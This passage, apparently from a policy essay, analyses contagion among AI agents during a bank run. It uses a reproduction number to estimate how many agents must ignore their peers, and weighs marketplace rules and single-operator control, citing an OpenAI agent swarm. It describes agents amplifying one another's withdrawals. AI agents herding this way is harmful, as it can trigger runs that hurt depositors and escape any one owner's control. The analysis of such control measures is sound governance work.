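Owners may have no reason to apply a measure even when they can. A customer whose deposit agent waits an extra ten minutes bears the whole loss if the bank fails, but most of the benefit of a calmer run goes to others. Rules that slow agents down therefore have to bind everyone who can withdraw. Better fact-checking is easier to introduce because it helps the owner who pays for it.

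The number of owners who need to cooperate depends on the reproduction number, R. If R is 1.5, more than a third of the agents must ignore their peers to bring R below 1, assuming those agents are spread evenly through the population. An owner with 10 percent of the agents can lower R only to 1.35. If R is 4, more than three quarters of the agents must ignore their peers, which is unlikely without a common rule.

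Agreed rules could provide this in a shared marketplace, where the operator can refuse access to agents that break them. On the open internet, no operator has that power over every agent, although banks, exchanges and large software repositories can limit what agents do on their own systems. Control by a single organisation is not enough either. OpenAI ran all the agents in the July swarm and the repository through which they found each other, so it could have restricted their messages without anyone else's consent.
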